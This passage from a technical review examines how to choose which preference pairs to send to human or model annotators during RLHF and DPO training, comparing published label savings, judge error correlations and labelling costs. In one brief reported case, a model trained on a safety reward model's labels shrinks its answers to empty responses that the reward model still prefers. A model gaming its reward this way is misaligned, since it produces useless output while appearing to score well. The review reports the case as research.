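Suppose a pool contains 100 pairs with a difference of (1, 0) and two with a difference of (0, 0.8), all predicted with equal certainty. Starting from an identity matrix, the shortcut gives each common pair a value of 0.01 and each rare pair 0.28, so a batch of two would contain both rare pairs. That batch has a determinant of 2.28, compared with 3.28 for one pair of each kind. Smaller batches leave less room for such copies, and the past-aware version can account for them in the next round.

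### Comparing responses to different prompts

Shen, Sun and Ton also allowed pairs of responses to different prompts. With 500 prompts and ten responses each, this raises the number of possible pairs from 22,500 to about 12.5 million. Learning became more efficient in most cases, whichever selection rule they used, and the rule that picks near ties improved the most. A likely reason is that two responses to the same prompt often have similar scores because their content is similar, while responses to different prompts can have similar scores but very different features.

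Comparing responses to different prompts would also put their scores on a common scale, which ordinary preference labels can't do. A reward model can make these comparisons easily because it gives every response a number, but people may find them hard. An annotator can say which of two poems about the sea is better, but it is much less clear what would make a poem better than the answer to an arithmetic problem. Shen, Sun and Ton acknowledge that the method requires people to judge all responses on one underlying scale, and their experiments assume that they do.

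### Tests of diversity in 2026

The closest recent test is *SPROUT* (2026), which concerns preference data for models that generate images. It predicts how useful each prompt will be for training. When it selected the prompts with the highest predictions, the batches contained far fewer distinct prompts, and the selection was unstable across different histories of labels. It therefore uses rejection sampling, which considers prompts at random and accepts each with a probability that depends on its prediction, leaving even the lowest-scoring prompts a small chance of selection.

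Other experiments chose training examples instead of preference queries, so they are only indirect evidence. *Data-DPO* (2026) selected 10% of a dataset to train models on images and text. Selecting by the target model's learned preference alone gave an average relative performance of 92.3, compared with 95.3 for random selection. Adding a diversity term raised it to 99.3. Combining diversity with a quality score, without the model's preference, gave 100.2.

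*Quality over Quantity* (2026) selected examples of chip-design code. Random selection from a filtered pool covered 88 of 100 clusters, while selection by difficulty covered only 72. The paper's method covers all 100 by reserving a place for each cluster. In audio classification, *Determinantal point process sampling for bioacoustic active learning* (2026) found that removing the determinantal step did more harm than removing any other component, lowering the average area under the learning curve from 0.50 to 0.46.

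Combining difficulty with diversity doesn't always help. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) found that difficulty-based rules covered less of the data and produced less accurate language models after fine-tuning. But a published method that balances difficulty and diversity did worse in most cases than the best rule based on difficulty alone. A diversity term can spread a batch over the wrong features, or spread it so widely that the original criterion has little effect on which queries are chosen.

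### Whether random choice is diverse enough

A random batch already resembles the pool and takes no extra computation to choose. Oh and colleagues call this "cheap diversity" and argue that it makes active selection hard to justify for modern language models. They suggest that the current model's responses are already informative enough for random pairs to provide a strong training signal. But the one rule they tested has no diversity term, and they say diversity-based rules still need to be tested. Their result is therefore a reason for caution about ranking by uncertainty or margin, not about selecting for diversity.

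Random selection is a strong alternative to a diversity rule for common subjects, but a weaker one for rare subjects. If a topic makes up 0.5% of the pool, a random batch of 128 queries misses it 53% of the time. Ten such batches together miss it less than 0.2% of the time, but they contain only about six queries on it. Six may be enough for a minor variation in style, but it is far too few for an unusual kind of dangerous request. A diversity rule is therefore most useful when the budget is small, the pool is full of near-copies, or a rare subject matters more than its frequency suggests.

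Selecting for diversity can also waste labels on easy queries. Suppose pair 3 in the first example compares a good answer with gibberish, and the model correctly gives the good answer a 95% chance of winning. The pair differs in a new direction, but its label is predictable. If we weight each score by the Fisher information, scaled so that a 50% prediction has weight 1, pair 3's score falls from 0.64 to 0.12. Pair 2, the near-copy, keeps its score of 0.46 if its prediction is even, so it becomes the better choice. Zhao and Jun's rule is meant to avoid labeling predictable pairs like pair 3.

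Irrelevant queries are harder to screen out. Garbled text and rare file formats are unlike everything else in a pool, so a rule that favors distant embeddings will tend to select them. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that BAL-PM depends heavily on the quality of the language model's features. They compare the risk to the "noisy TV" problem, in which a program rewarded for novelty gets stuck on random static.

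The weight of the diversity term also affects which prompts are selected. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) gives each prompt a score of $-(\gamma - 0.5)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the model's predicted success rate, and adds a weighted term for the diversity of the batch. A prompt that the model is predicted to solve half the time scores 0, and one that it is predicted to always solve scores −0.25. The always-solved prompt enters the batch first if its weighted diversity bonus is more than 0.25 higher than the other's.

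A developer can limit this problem by removing unsuitable prompts and obvious comparisons, then spreading the batch over the rest. Removing every comparison that looks obvious would hide mistakes shared by all the heads of an ensemble, so it makes sense to reserve a few places in each batch for random queries from the unfiltered pool.

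## Asking people only about doubtful pairs

The rules so far pick some pairs for labelling and leave the others out of training. A developer can instead have every pair labelled and choose an annotator for each. The annotator can be the language model itself, a small reward model, a strong judge model or a person, usually in rising order of cost.

### The routing procedure

Most of these methods share the following steps:

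1. Get a cheap label for every pair.
2. Give each label a doubt score.
3. Set a threshold for the score.
4. Keep the cheap labels below the threshold.
5. Send the other pairs to a costlier annotator and use the new labels instead.
6. Train on the combined set, and perhaps repeat the process with the updated model.

Suppose cheap labels for 10,000 pairs include 2,000 errors, and the budget covers 3,000 costly labels that are right 95% of the time. Using the costly labels on random pairs leaves 1,550 errors. If the 3,000 pairs with the highest doubt scores contain 1,200 of the errors, using the costly labels on those pairs leaves 950. But doubtful pairs are often hard for everybody. If the costly annotator is right on only 80% of them, 1,400 errors remain, just 150 fewer than with random choice.

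*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to set the threshold with a small sample of human labels. The developer chooses an acceptable rate of disagreement with people, such as 15%, and has people label about 500 pairs. Starting from the strictest threshold, the developer calculates an upper bound on the disagreement among the pairs the judge would decide, and relaxes the threshold until the bound would exceed 15%. On real chatbot conversations, a cascade of three judge models decided 63% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. The guarantee covers the average over the pairs the judges decide, so they can still disagree with people most of the time on one kind of pair.

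### Training on the model's own predictions

The cheapest annotator is the model in training. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, compute DPO's implicit rewards for both responses and ask for a label only if they differ by less than 1.5. Otherwise, the model has given one response at least an 82% chance of winning, and they train on that prediction as if it were a label. (The inequality in the paper's formula is the wrong way round, as the text and results make clear.)

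They started from a seven-billion-parameter model without preference training and used a dataset of 62,000 labelled pairs, revealing a label only when the method asked for it. The average below covers six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Training | Labels used | Average | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
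|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.29 | 40.36 | 27.90 |
| Ordinary DPO, partway through | 35,700 | 58.60 | 41.41 | 30.17 |
| Ordinary DPO, complete | 62,000 | 58.66 | 41.88 | 29.72 |
| Own predictions above 1.0 | 16,000 | 58.12 | 48.41 | 20.39 |
| Own predictions above 1.3 | 24,000 | 58.59 | 47.56 | 24.41 |
| Own predictions above 1.5 | 32,000 | 59.01 | 45.52 | 28.51 |
| Own predictions above 1.8 | 43,000 | 58.80 | 43.20 | 29.26 |
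| Confident pairs above 1.0 left out | 40,000 | 58.44 | 41.62 | 28.73 |

With a threshold of 1.5, the method used 52% of the labels and scored slightly higher on average than ordinary DPO. This is weak evidence that routing saves labels, because ordinary DPO had already made almost all of its improvement after 35,700 labels. The method's lead also came entirely from TruthfulQA. On the other five benchmarks, it averaged 61.7 and ordinary DPO averaged 62.0.

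The more the model relied on its own predictions, the better it did on TruthfulQA and the worse it did on mathematics, where a threshold of 1.0 left it well below its starting point. At that threshold, the method used 16,000 labels, compared with 40,000 when it left confident pairs out of training. Training on confident pairs probably reduced the number of labels because a model's own prediction always matches the preference it already has, so training on that prediction widens the margin and makes the model more certain about similar pairs. Training on a wrong prediction has the same effect, and confident predictions were often wrong in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

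Ji and colleagues also prove that a simpler algorithm, which assumes a linear reward, needs a number of labels at most proportional to $d^2/\Delta^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors, however many prompts arrive. Here $d$ is the number of features and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in reward between a prompt's best response and any worse one. This algorithm requests labels in feature directions that earlier labels haven't covered. The DPO version uses the predicted margin instead, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't apply to it.

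### Sending uncertain pairs to a strong judge

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, try to route only pairs with high epistemic uncertainty, since even a better judge can't settle a pair on which people are evenly split. Their reward model reads both responses together and predicts the difference in reward. Its doubt score has almost the same form as the Laplace approximation:

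$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\,\phi}$$

Here $\phi$ contains the pair's features, $\lambda$ is a constant, and $\Sigma$ is the inverse of the Laplace approximation's matrix for the training pairs, in which near ties get more weight. The score is close to 1 for pairs that resemble the training data and rises for unfamiliar ones.

The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 6,800 preference pairs. Pairs with a score above the threshold went to DeepSeek-R1, a large model that reasons at length before it answers. These are the accuracies on two benchmarks for reward models, compared with sending the same number of pairs at random:

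| Share sent to the judge | RewardBench, by doubt | RewardBench, at random | RM-Bench, by doubt | RM-Bench, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| About 2% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| 9–11% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 24–27% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 42–44% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending 42% of the pairs produced 86% of the improvement from sending them all. On RM-Bench, which is designed to mislead reward models with differences in style, sending 44% produced 69% of the improvement.

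Doubtful pairs also took the judge longer. Routing 24% of RewardBench pairs by doubt took 540 seconds, compared with 361 for the same number chosen at random. But in about 540 seconds, routing by doubt still reached higher accuracy, 90.6% compared with 89.1% for random routing.

The benefit was smaller when the researchers used the combined system to train a language model by reinforcement learning. With about 18% of comparisons sent to the judge, the trained model's win rate on Arena-Hard was 29.8%, compared with 28.5% for random routing and 28.1% for the reward model alone. One run with random routing scored 26.5%, lower than the reward model alone, so differences of a point or two could easily be noise. The system used each of the judge's answers only once and did not add it to the reward model's training data.

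### Choosing the pairs that people correct

In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda and colleagues learned the routing rule from data, predicting from a pair's features whether a human label would help. This can catch pairs that the cheap annotator gets confidently wrong, but the developer first needs training pairs labeled by both humans and the cheap annotator.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) looks for mistakes in GPT-4o's preference labels by checking whether they are consistent with each other. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model is trained on those labels. If the reward model then scores GPT-4o's preferred response well above the other, the label is consistent with the general pattern and probably correct. If it scores the preferred response far below the other, the method reverses the label without asking anyone. People start with the pairs just short of that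 point, where the preferred response scores below the other by a smaller margin.

The reward model then trains again on the corrected labels, and the process repeats. Each human label appears four times in the training data, and the method leaves out many of the pairs whose cheap labels look unreliable. In a test with GPT-4o mini as the cheap annotator, accuracy on Anthropic's dialogues rose from 75.0% to 87.7% over five rounds with these two steps, but only to 75.8% without them.

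People labelled 6% of the dialogues and 7% of a set of Reddit summaries. The final reward model relabelled each full dataset for DPO, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the resulting models with a version that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning:

| Source of the labels | Dialogues | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs labelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
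| GPT-4o, with people correcting selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

However, the experiment reused stored labels, and these were not purely human. To remove annotators' mistakes, the researchers trained a reward model on all the original labels and reversed every label that didn't match its predictions, 25% of the dialogues and 20% of the summaries. The "human" labels therefore match one reward model's predictions, which makes them unusually easy for another reward model to learn. Real annotators would probably make many of their mistakes on the pairs that the method sends them, so the 6–7% estimates what perfectly consistent annotators could achieve.

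*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a similar division of labour on a much larger scale. People verified some of the pairs, and judge models guided by those labels handled most of the rest. The process reduced 40 million pairs to 26 million, which were used to train the Skywork reward models in several experiments above.

### Disagreement as a doubt score

Another way to find doubtful labels is to have several judge models label each pair and send a person the pairs on which the models disagree. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared this with other doubt scores. A small model predicted the preferences of many invented people, called personas, from their profiles. The researchers then replaced 20% of its predictions with the dataset's labels.

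Their own score compares the small model's predicted probability, $p$, with the average prediction of three larger models, $\mu$. It estimates the squared error of the small model's label:

$$s = \mu(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)p^2 = (p-\mu)^2 + \mu(1-\mu)$$

The second form shows that a pair scores highly if the small model's prediction is far from the larger models' predictions or if those are close to 50%. Suppose the small model gives one response a 90% chance of being preferred and all three larger models give it 20%. Disagreement among the larger models is zero and the small model's uncertainty is low, but $s$ is 0.65, compared with 0.25 for a pair that every model puts at 50%.

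These are the results for personas from Africa, where 100% would mean that every label was exactly right:

| How the 20% were chosen | Average persona | Worst-served tenth of personas |
|---|---|---|
| No replacements | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| Largest predicted margin | 82.9% | 78.5% |
| Random | 85.5% | 81.8% |
| Small model's own uncertainty | 86.8% | 81.8% |
| Disagreement among the larger models | 87.4% | 83.6% |
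| Estimated error, $s$ | 90.4% | 87.5% |

Choosing pairs by the small model's uncertainty was no better than choosing at random for the personas it served worst, presumably because the model was often confidently wrong about them. Muldrew and colleagues' large-margin rule did worse than random choice because it asks people about the pairs the small model is surest of, for which the model's own label is already available here.

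In a later test, the researchers trained the small model with DPO on the mixed labels, using a version of $s$ that also prioritized one group and badly served personas. This recovered 75–86% of the average improvement from using the dataset's labels throughout. Using the small model's uncertainty instead of $s$, with the same priorities, recovered 40–49%. But the preferences were synthetic, and the method runs three large models on every pair. A developer who runs them could also use their average as the cheap label.

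### When the judges agree and are wrong

Like the heads of an ensemble, judge models can all make the same mistake. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how often this happens with nine models from seven families. The main test used 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with 100 human answers. The judges all agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%.

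Routing by disagreement would therefore have sent people 681 of the 1,000 questions, including about 250 that the majority of judges got wrong. People would never have seen the other 29 or so that the majority got wrong, about a tenth of its errors.

Judges of preference pairs also share errors. A standard formula converts the average correlation $\rho$ between the errors of $n$ judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

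$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

On RewardBench pairs, Kohli's nine judges were worth two independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten judges based on five small open models were worth 3.5, while GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 together were worth only 1.4. Those three were right on 91–93% of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At an 8% error rate, that correlation means a second judge repeats about 60% of the first one's mistakes.

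Choosing judges from different companies therefore isn't enough. Mixing strong and weak judges helps more, because the two groups' errors had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the equivalent number from 1.9 to 3.8. But for routing, the weak judges would cause many false alarms, since they were right on only about two-thirds of the pairs.

Passing doubtful cases to a stronger judge can fail for the same reason. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that more expensive language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheap specialized judge, so a cascade gained little. DeepSeek-R1 did much better than the reward model it supported, but that reward model was trained on fewer than 7,000 pairs.

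Training on labels from a language model can also make a classifier more confident in its errors, so people who check only its low-confidence predictions would find fewer of them. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) examined errors by classifiers of hate speech on TikTok. Those made with over 90% confidence were 2–14% of all errors after training on human labels, but 11–30% after training on one language model's labels and 21–39% after training on another's.

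A developer can estimate the hidden errors by having people label a random sample of the pairs that the judges consider settled. If the judges' labels are wrong for 9% of those pairs, a sample of 200 should contain about 18 errors, which is enough to reveal the problem and may show what the errors have in common.

### How well people agree on doubtful pairs

People also find doubtful pairs hard. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels per pair and measured the share of annotators who agreed with the majority. That share averaged 90% on pairs that their judge models decided and 81.5% on pairs that the models left undecided. An average of 81.5% is weaker agreement than it may seem, because random labels would average 69–75% in groups of that size.

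*JudgeProfile* (2026) asked seven people about 21 pairs on which judge models had disagreed, plus two controls. The chance that two participants agreed on a pair ranged from 40%, an almost even split, to 100%. This range shows that disagreement between judges can mean either a mistake or a real difference in taste. It doesn't show how common such splits are, because the researchers chose the pairs deliberately.

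One person's answer to a doubtful pair may therefore be little more reliable than the cheap label it replaces. Asking several people helps but uses up the savings. In Jung and colleagues' test with a 15% limit on disagreement, the judges declined 37% of the pairs. Getting three human labels for each of those would take 1.1 labels per pair in the whole dataset, more than having one person label everything. Annotators should also answer without seeing the cheap label, because people tend to defer to a model's suggestion, as *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) notes from earlier research.

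## What the reported savings in labels are worth

Published savings in labels range from none to more than tenfold, but the studies compare different things. The table gives each saving as a factor $s$, the number of labels the comparison method needs for every label the selection rule needs. A rule that needs 33% fewer labels has an $s$ of 1.5. "Stored labels" already existed in a dataset, and the researchers revealed them only when the rule selected them.

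| Study | Saving, $s$ | Compared with | Annotator | Model size (parameters) | What was trained | Did only the selection vary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | over 10 | offline training | simulator | 9 billion | reward model and language model | no, also online training |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | about 10 | passive sampling | simulator | Gemini Nano | reward model | no, also an ensemble |
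| *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* | over 8 | random choice | sentiment classifier | GPT-2 | reward model | yes |
| Melikidze and colleagues | 6–12 for DPO, 1.5 for reward models | pairs chosen without active selection | judge model | 8 billion | language model or reward model | yes for DPO |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 2–5 | passive online training | reward model | 1–7 billion | language model | no, also extra labels from an ensemble |
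| Ji and colleagues | 1.9 | DPO on every label | stored labels | 7 billion | language model | no, also the model's own predictions |
| Melo and colleagues | 1.5 on Reddit posts, 3.1 on news | random choice | people (stored labels) | 7–140 billion, frozen | reward model | yes |
| Muldrew and colleagues | about 1.5 on film reviews, 2 on summaries | random choice | GPT-4 | 0.8 billion | language model | yes |
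| Gleave and Irving | none | random choice | people (stored labels) | 0.4 billion | reward model | yes |
| Oh and colleagues | none that was consistent | random choice | reward models and GPT-5 | 1.7–7 billion | language model | yes |

The two studies that used human labels found label savings of at most a factor of 3.1. Every larger upper figure comes from a study that used an automatic annotator. The table leaves out the thousandfold saving projected by Asghari and colleagues, because nobody has measured it. It also leaves out *RLTHF*, in which people labelled only 6–7% of the pairs but GPT-4o labelled all of them.

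### How a saving can mislead

The value of a reported saving depends most on the baseline. Asghari and colleagues tuned their offline baseline and kept its best checkpoint, so their tenfold gain doesn't come from comparison with a carelessly trained model. But a developer who already updates the model between batches has part of that gain and would save less by adding selection.

A baseline can also be trained on more labels than necessary. Ji and colleagues' 1.9-fold saving is relative to DPO trained on all 62,000 labels. But ordinary DPO had almost reached its final score after 35,700 labels, and relative to that number the saving is 1.1-fold.

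When the baseline improves slowly, a tiny difference in quality can look like a large saving. Muldrew and colleagues' twofold saving on summaries would have disappeared if the win rate with 256 selected labels had been 1 percentage point lower.

Random choice may not be the best alternative to active selection either. With DPO on UltraFeedback, the fixed pair of Qwen models needed no labels and did slightly better than the selection rules of Melikidze and colleagues, though it did much worse for training reward models.

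Several studies use one simulator or reward model both to label the queries and to judge the result, which can hide serious failures. In an extreme example, Oh and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on labels from Beaver, a safety reward model. Its responses averaged 206 characters at the start, 59 after 200 training steps and zero after 500. Beaver still scored the empty responses above the original model's more than 70% of the time, probably because an empty response can't be harmful.

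Repeated runs help separate a real saving from luck, but they don't always repeat the whole experiment. Asghari and colleagues don't state how many runs their curves are based on. Melikidze and colleagues used five random seeds to test the stability of their two new rules, but kept the same responses and grades each time. The small spread they found therefore reflects variation from selection and training, but not from generating the data.

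Counting savings in pairs can also leave out work that the annotator did. Melikidze and colleagues had their judge model grade all 30 responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, or 1.8 million responses, before simulating any selection. Labelling one random pair per prompt would have required only 120,000 grades. They graded every response to make many comparisons possible, and their new rules don't need the extra grades. But picking the best and worst of 30 responses requires grading all of them, so that method saves no judging even if it produces a small dataset.

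### A test on newer models

*Random Is Hard to Beat*, by Oh and colleagues, is the broadest direct test of whether selection beats random choice in online DPO. They compared Muldrew and colleagues' combined entropy and margin rule with random selection of pairs from the same kind of on-policy responses, using the same number of labels.

The four language models were Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, Gemma with 2 billion, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. The three tasks were harmlessness and helpfulness, with prompts from Anthropic's dataset, and general instruction following, with prompts from UltraFeedback. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred responses in 10,000 examples, then trained for 625 steps of online DPO with a LoRA adapter.

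The annotator was one of three reward models or one of three versions of GPT-5. The same annotator judged the trained model against its starting point. The researchers also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to catch problems that such a judge can miss. They repeated each run with three seeds.

These are the results with GPT-5 annotators:

| Model and task | Annotator | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, selected |
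|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.06 | +1.18 |
| Qwen3, harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Gemma, harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | 68.5% | 65.1% | +0.33 | +0.79 |
| Qwen2.5, instructions | GPT-5 nano | 53.4% | 49.1% | +0.31 | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5, instructions | GPT-5 mini | 58.1% | 51.6% | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5, instructions | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |

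Random choice had a higher win rate than active selection in all six comparisons. On the instruction task, two of the three models trained on selected pairs did no better than their starting point. On the harmlessness task, selection preserved benchmark accuracy slightly better, so there was a trade-off between accuracy and win rate.

The study covers 27 combinations of task, model and annotator. Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 and active selection in 10. In six of those 10, the models trained on randomly chosen data had lost more than 9 points of benchmark accuracy on average, a sign that some runs had collapsed. In the other four, active selection led by 2 percentage points or less.

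The only benefit Oh and colleagues see in selection is that it prevents collapse. When Gemma was trained for harmlessness with Beaver's labels, its benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.55 points with random choice and rose by 0.06 with selection. The standard deviation for random choice was 15.9 points, which is what three runs would produce if two lost almost nothing and the third lost about 28. With DeBERTa as the reward model instead, accuracy fell by an average of 12.35 points with random choice and 0.39 with selection.

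This protection was unreliable. On UltraFeedback with the Skywork reward model, Gemma lost over 9 points under both methods. With DeBERTa on the same task, Llama lost 9.4 points under selection and gained 1.1 under random choice. Across all 27 combinations, the average loss exceeded 9 points in six under random choice and in three under selection. With three runs each, that difference could be luck. A developer who fears collapse could also track benchmark accuracy during training and stop when it falls.

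*CoAct* reports a contrary result for the same rule on school mathematics problems. The starting model solved 23.5% of them. After four rounds of labelling, it solved 39.4% with the combined rule and 34.6% with random choice. Random choice took three rounds to reach about the 31.8% that the rule reached in two, which corresponds to an $s$ of 1.5. On a harder set of competition problems, the rule and random choice performed almost equally after the first round.

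Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. Oh and colleagues suggest that on their tasks, training mainly changes the style of models that already know enough to answer, so almost any sample of pairs is good enough. A model that fails three-quarters of its mathematics problems has more to learn, and it could learn much more from some pairs than from others. Oh and colleagues did not test mathematics or code.

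The study was also limited to one selection rule, which wasn't designed for diversity or for a large quality gap, and to models with seven billion parameters or fewer. Larger models might respond differently. The result is therefore strong evidence against ranking by entropy and implicit margin, but it doesn't settle whether rules that use an ensemble can save labels.

### When selection pays for itself

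Suppose selection needs $n$ labels and random choice needs $sn$ to train an equally good model. A label costs $c$, and selection adds $k$ in computing for every label it chooses. Random choice then costs $snc$ and selection costs $n(c+k)$, so selection is cheaper if

$$c(s-1) > k$$

With $s = 1.3$, selection can use up to 30 cents of extra computing per chosen label when a person's label costs one dollar, but only 0.3 cents when a judge model's label costs one cent.

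This can be applied to the running times that Oh and colleagues measured. One cycle of selecting data and updating the model took 181 seconds with their rule and 9 seconds with random choice, or 20.2 times as long. If the processor costs $3 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 14 cents. Spread over a batch of 64 labels, that is 0.2 cents per label. (They give the times in seconds per query, so the 14 cents may apply to a single label.)

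Even 14 cents of extra computing per one-dollar label would be worthwhile if $s$ were above 1.14. The twentyfold overhead is therefore a weak argument against selection when humans label the data. The stronger argument is that the rule saved no labels, in which case no extra computing is worthwhile.

Fewer labels also mean fewer responses to generate, which the simple condition leaves out. Melikidze and colleagues provide enough information for a fuller estimate. Generating 30 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt took about 600 GPU-hours, grading them took another 600, and running the selection loop took 32. If we assume that costs are proportional to the number of responses, collecting the pairs would take this long:

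| Method | Pairs | Generating | Grading | Selecting | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 60,000 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| Active selection | 10,000 | 100 | 7 | 5 | 112 |
| Active selection | 5,000 | 50 | 3 | 3 | 56 |

If a judge model labels the pairs, selection breaks even at about 7,100 pairs, or an $s$ of 8.4. A sixfold saving in labels would therefore increase the computing needed to collect the data, though it would reduce the computing for the final training. If people label the pairs, the difference of a few dozen GPU-hours would hardly matter compared with the cost of 50,000 labels.

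The condition also assumes that selected labels cost the same as random ones. Rules that select doubtful pairs may break this assumption, because such pairs take longer to judge. In Xu, Lu and colleagues' experiment, a judge model needed about 50% more time for doubtful pairs than for random ones. If people slowed down as much and charged by the hour, a rule with $s = 1.3$ would lose money even before counting the cost of computing. Rules that select pairs with a wide quality gap might instead make labels cheaper.

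The savings reported in simulations leave out the labels needed to tune the selection rule. Melikidze and colleagues searched over three settings of their reward model, with 12 possible combinations for each selection rule. They could try them all without new judging because every response already had a grade. A developer with human annotators would have to buy new labels for each trial, because different settings can pick different pairs. Twelve trials with 10,000 labels each could require up to 120,000 labels, twice as many as the random baseline used. To avoid this, a developer would need to adopt settings that had worked elsewhere and accept a smaller saving.

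### What labels cost

Public prices for preference labels are scarce. CostBench's *All Surge AI Plans & Pricing* (2026) lists a price of $1.50 per comparison from Surge AI, a data-labelling company, as of April 2026. This is weak evidence, since CostBench is a price-comparison site and large buyers negotiate their own contracts.

Other kinds of annotation give a rough range for the cost of a preference label. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, labelling a short TikTok comment cost about 8.3 cents with human annotators and about 0.1 cents with GPT-5.2. Comparing two long responses would cost more with either.

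A usable label can cost much more than the advertised price. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro? (2026)*, researchers paid crowdworkers 41 cents per example to decide whether "they" referred to one person or several. They discarded the work of unreliable annotators but still had to pay for it, which raised the cost to 93 cents per usable example. Students recruited locally cost 69 cents.

Experts are far more expensive. *Metric Match (2026)* puts the cost of an oncologist's annotation at up to $500 an hour, so a six-minute comparison would cost up to $50.

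The table shows how much extra computing each of these prices allows per chosen label:

| Annotator and task | Cost of a label | Allowance if $s$ = 1.3 | Allowance if $s$ = 2 | Allowance if $s$ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, short comment | $0.001 | $0.0003 | $0.001 | $0.009 |
| Crowdworker, short comment | $0.083 | $0.025 | $0.083 | $0.75 |
| Crowdworker, usable label on "they" | $0.93 | $0.28 | $0.93 | $8.37 |
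| Surge AI, comparison | $1.50 | $0.45 | $1.50 | $13.50 |
| Oncologist, six-minute comparison | $50 | $15 | $50 | $450 |

Even a small saving in labels would pay for almost any of the rules in the earlier sections if each label cost as much as the oncologist's, but at GPT-5.2's price the developer might as well label more random pairs.

Because judge labels are so much cheaper, a developer could also buy many of them in place of a few well-chosen human labels. A theorem in *CoAct* suggests that if a cheap annotator gives the wrong label with probability $\epsilon$, its label is worth about $(1-2\epsilon)^2$ of a correct one. At an error rate of 25%, four cheap labels would replace one correct label, and the four would cost 0.4 cents in total at GPT-5.2's price for short comments. But the theorem assumes that errors are random. Judge models tend to repeat the same mistakes, and more labels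 from them would reinforce those mistakes instead of averaging them out. Human labels are therefore most valuable where judges make systematic errors.

### Evidence from people and from production

There appears to be no published trial in which people labelled new language-model responses as a selection rule chose them and labelled a random comparison group in the same way. The studies by Gleave and Irving, Melo and colleagues, and Belakaria and colleagues used human preferences, but the labels had all been collected before the selection rule was applied. Such stored labels can't show whether annotators slow down or become less consistent when most of their queries are difficult. They also exist only for old responses, so they can't be used to test the on-policy loops for which the largest savings are reported.

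One reason for the gap is that researchers have to buy the labels they hope to show are unnecessary. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* lists $44 for the 530 human labels its active-learning classifier used, but the researchers had paid $416 to label all 5,000 comments, including 1,200 kept for evaluation.

Even so, a useful trial needn't be very expensive. Muldrew and colleagues ran their summary experiment with nine seeds, using up to 512 labels per run. Repeating this with human labelers to compare one selection rule with random choice would take 9,216 labels, or about $14,000 at $1.50 each, plus the cost of judging the results.

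The reported savings are small compared with what developers already spend. In his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert (2026) describes a contract of about $500,000 for human preference data as a smaller one. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He also writes that academic studies find judge labels about as good as human ones, but that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. These laboratories therefore have little reason to publish how they choose queries, and their silence doesn't show that they choose at random.

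More is known about open models. Melikidze and colleagues report that the developers of Zephyr, Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 applied one fixed selection strategy to every prompt, regardless of how uncertain the response quality was. Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 used delta learning, which needs no labels. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* pipeline used both people and judge models, and gave the judges up to eight labelled examples with each new pair. These examples get more use out of each trusted label without necessarily changing which pairs people see.

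Commercial labelling also makes frequent updates difficult. In the contract that Lambert describes, data arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks, and developers often discard much of the early data because its quality is poor. Annotators for subjects such as mathematics and code have to be booked weeks ahead. Under such a contract, a selection rule could be updated with new labels perhaps five times. Asghari and colleagues' method updated its models after every 64 labels, or about 300 times over 20,000 labels.

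A contract may also fix the number of labels in advance. Selection then can't reduce the bill, and its value depends on how much it improves a model trained on the same number of labels. Most of the savings in the first table would look smaller on that measure. In Muldrew and colleagues' experiment on summaries, for example, a twofold saving at 256 labels corresponded to a win rate just 1 percentage point higher.
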